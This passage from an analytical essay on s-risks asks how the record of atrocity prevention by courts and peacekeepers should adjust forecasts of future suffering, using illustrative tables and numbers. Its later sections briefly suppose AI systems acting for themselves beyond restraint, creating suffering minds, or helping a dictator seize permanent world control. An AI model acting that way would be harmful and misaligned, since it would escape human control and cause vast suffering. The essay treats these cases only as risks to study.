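| Assumptions | Change to a rate from before the institutions | Change to a rate from their own period |
|---|---|---|
| 30% cut, half of actors reached, a fifth carries over | −3% | +14% |
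| The same, but nothing carries over | None | +18% |
| The same, but everything carries over | −15% | None |
| The same, but the effect doubles in future | −30% | −18% |
| 10% cut, half reached, a fifth carries over | −1% | +4% |
| 50% cut, four-fifths reached, a fifth carries over | −8% | +53% |
| 10% more killing, half reached, a fifth carries over | +1% | −4% |

The last row covers the possibility that courts do more harm than good, for example by making wars longer. In the row above it, the institutions have been very effective but will mostly stop working, so a forecast based on recent history would be much too optimistic. Evidence that prevention has worked is reassuring about the future only to the extent that prevention will keep working. For a forecaster who uses recent data, institutional learning justifies a lower estimate of future suffering only if the institutions become more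 effective than they have been so far.

Most datasets mix the two periods. The Security Council first told peacekeepers to protect civilians in 1999, and 27 of the 81 years from 1945 to 2025 fall in or after that year. If the institutions' effect began then, the average for the whole period would be 95 on the same scale, and the forecaster should raise that average by only about 2%.

If only the institutions changed between the periods, the two methods should give the same answer, 97. If the recent figure were 60 instead of 85, raising it by 14% would give 68, far below the 97 from the older data. Other changes, such as the end of Cold War sponsorship, would have to explain the gap, and the forecaster would need to decide whether those changes will last. That decision would affect the estimate much more than the correction for institutions does.

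Chance also matters more than the 3% adjustment. Even if atrocities were independent of one another, Conley and Hazlett's count of 43 very large ones would be compatible with a true rate about 28% lower or 35% higher. Because atrocities cluster, the real uncertainty is wider. Adjusting in the right direction avoids a mistake in reasoning, but no forecast of future atrocities is precise enough for a 3% change to matter.

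### Typical atrocities and the worst ones

Estimating suffering requires knowing how severe atrocities are as well as how often they occur, because some are vastly worse than others. Expected suffering is the sum of the suffering in each possible future multiplied by that future's probability. Baumann compares three futures: one without severe suffering, one with about as much as today, and one with suffering on an astronomical scale. People who focus on suffering risks believe the third is so much worse than the second that preventing it matters most, even though it is less likely.

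Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ordinary atrocities are certain to cause one unit of suffering over the next century, and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that causes a million units. The catastrophe then accounts for 1,000 of the 1,001 expected units. Cutting ordinary atrocities by 15% lowers the expected total by 0.015%, while cutting the chance of the catastrophe by 1% lowers it by about 1%. If the catastrophe would cause only 1,000 units, it and ordinary atrocities each account for half of the expected total, and cutting ordinary atrocities by 15% lowers that total by 7.5%.

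Nobody knows which of these examples is closer to the truth. Baumann is unsure how much of the expected suffering lies in the worst cases, and he recommends a moderate focus on them. He also warns against reasoning in which a tiny probability of an enormous harm outweighs everything else. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that the probability of such a catastrophe is impossible to calculate but too high to ignore, which is a weaker claim than saying the catastrophe is likely.

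If extreme cases account for most future suffering, estimates should depend on whether institutions can restrain the actors capable of the worst atrocities, not on the share of all actors they restrain. Courts and peacekeepers have mostly restrained rebels, militias and governments that need foreign help. But Hitler, Stalin and Mao ruled great powers. A ruler of Russia or China who acted as Stalin or Mao did would now have nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council. An AI system acting for itself, or a small group that controlled one, might be even harder to restrain.

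If the regimes do not affect such actors now or in the future, learning about ordinary atrocities does not change the risk from those actors, and neither the 3% reduction nor the 14% increase applies to it. That risk is also much harder to estimate, because deaths from violence are heavy-tailed and no atrocity on an astronomical scale has ever happened, so there is no base rate to adjust.

Prevention could still reduce the extreme risk indirectly. Althaus and Baumann think that revolutions and political instability help malevolent people rise to power. Hitler, for example, came to power in a country that had lost a war and was in an economic depression. Mediators who settle a civil war may therefore unknowingly keep a future dictator from taking power. No study of peacekeeping or mediation could detect this effect, because the dictator's rule would never have happened.

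### Suffering that does not resemble atrocity

Because atrocities are deliberate, the record of preventing them bears mainly on intentional harm, and much future suffering might be unintentional. In *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni distinguishes suffering that intelligent beings inflict intentionally from suffering that is a side effect of pursuing other goals and from suffering that arises without anyone's involvement.

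Factory farming is the clearest existing example of harm as a side effect. Farmers and shoppers want cheap meat and do not want the animals to suffer, yet the Center on Long-Term Risk judges that technology has so far made things worse for animals. Governments generally permit the practice, and no international court could try anyone for it. An AI system indifferent to suffering might similarly cause it by creating artificial minds as workers or simulating whole populations for research. Whether societies are learning to avoid this kind of harm depends on whom they recognise as able to suffer, and the history of animal protection is better evidence about that than the history of the Genocide Convention.

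The adjustment for atrocity prevention should therefore apply only to the risk of deliberate harm. If deliberate harm made up a third of the total risk, the 14% increase would raise the total by less than 5%.

The total risk of catastrophe also depends on how many possible causes there are and whether they are independent. If ten causes are independent and each has a 1% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 9.6%. But if all ten depend on the same underlying failure, such as governments losing control of advanced AI, the chance could be as low as 1%. A world that governed AI well would probably prevent several of these catastrophes at once, so the Center for Reducing Suffering goes too far in calling the causes independent. Learning in one area could therefore help in others, even if courts and peacekeepers played no part in that learning.

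### Warnings and irreversible events

People might learn faster after a smaller disaster. The Nuremberg trial opened six months after Germany surrendered, and the Security Council created the Rwanda tribunal about four months after the genocide ended. Althaus and Baumann mention that the Second World War may have made the world more stable in the long run by leading to the United Nations. A massacre by autonomous weapons might similarly frighten governments into accepting rules they now resist. If so, the institutions could become more effective than they have been, as in the fourth row of the table.

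But rules can change much faster than behaviour. Two years after the Rwanda tribunal was founded, Rwandan troops and their allies were killing refugees in Congo. The Nuremberg trial also depended on total victory. A warning helps only if the people who take it seriously still have enough power to act and the later danger resembles the earlier one. Governments that had learned from Rwanda to give peacekeepers stronger mandates could not overcome Russia's vetoes over Syria.

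An irreversible catastrophe might also come without warning. If warnings are nine times as likely as irreversible catastrophes, the catastrophe will come first in one case out of ten, and even perfect learning from warnings would not prevent it.

Baumann accepts that later decisions can change most of what people do now, unless some outcome becomes locked in. Althaus and Baumann describe an extreme case of such lock-in, in which a malevolent dictator takes over the world with the help of AI and becomes immortal by uploading his mind to a computer. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released large numbers of prisoners from the labour camps, and after Mao died in 1976, China's new leaders abandoned many of his policies. A ruler who could not die or lose power would prevent this kind of correction.

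The record of institutional learning cannot show how societies would cope with a ruler who never lost power. It comes entirely from atrocities that ended and left somebody free to hold an inquiry or draft a treaty. This selection effect makes learning look more dependable than it would be if some atrocities were permanent. The Khmer Rouge held power for less than four years. A regime that was as deadly each year and lasted for 400 would cause more than a hundred times as much suffering, even if such regimes were no more common.

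A permanent regime would not necessarily keep committing atrocities. Most of the atrocities in Conley and Hazlett's data ended without anyone overthrowing the perpetrators. Baumann notes that a totalitarian regime is not necessarily a large suffering risk. The danger is greatest if the ruler wants suffering for its own sake, or does not care about minds that suffer as a side effect of his plans.

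Governments would need to set up safeguards against an irreversible event before it happened. The Center for Reducing Suffering calls for institutions that can resist the lock-in of harmful values. But an institution strong enough to stop any government would be dangerous if a dictator captured it. Baumann suggests spreading future technology so that no single actor could cause astronomical suffering, but finds it hard to see how anyone would do this.
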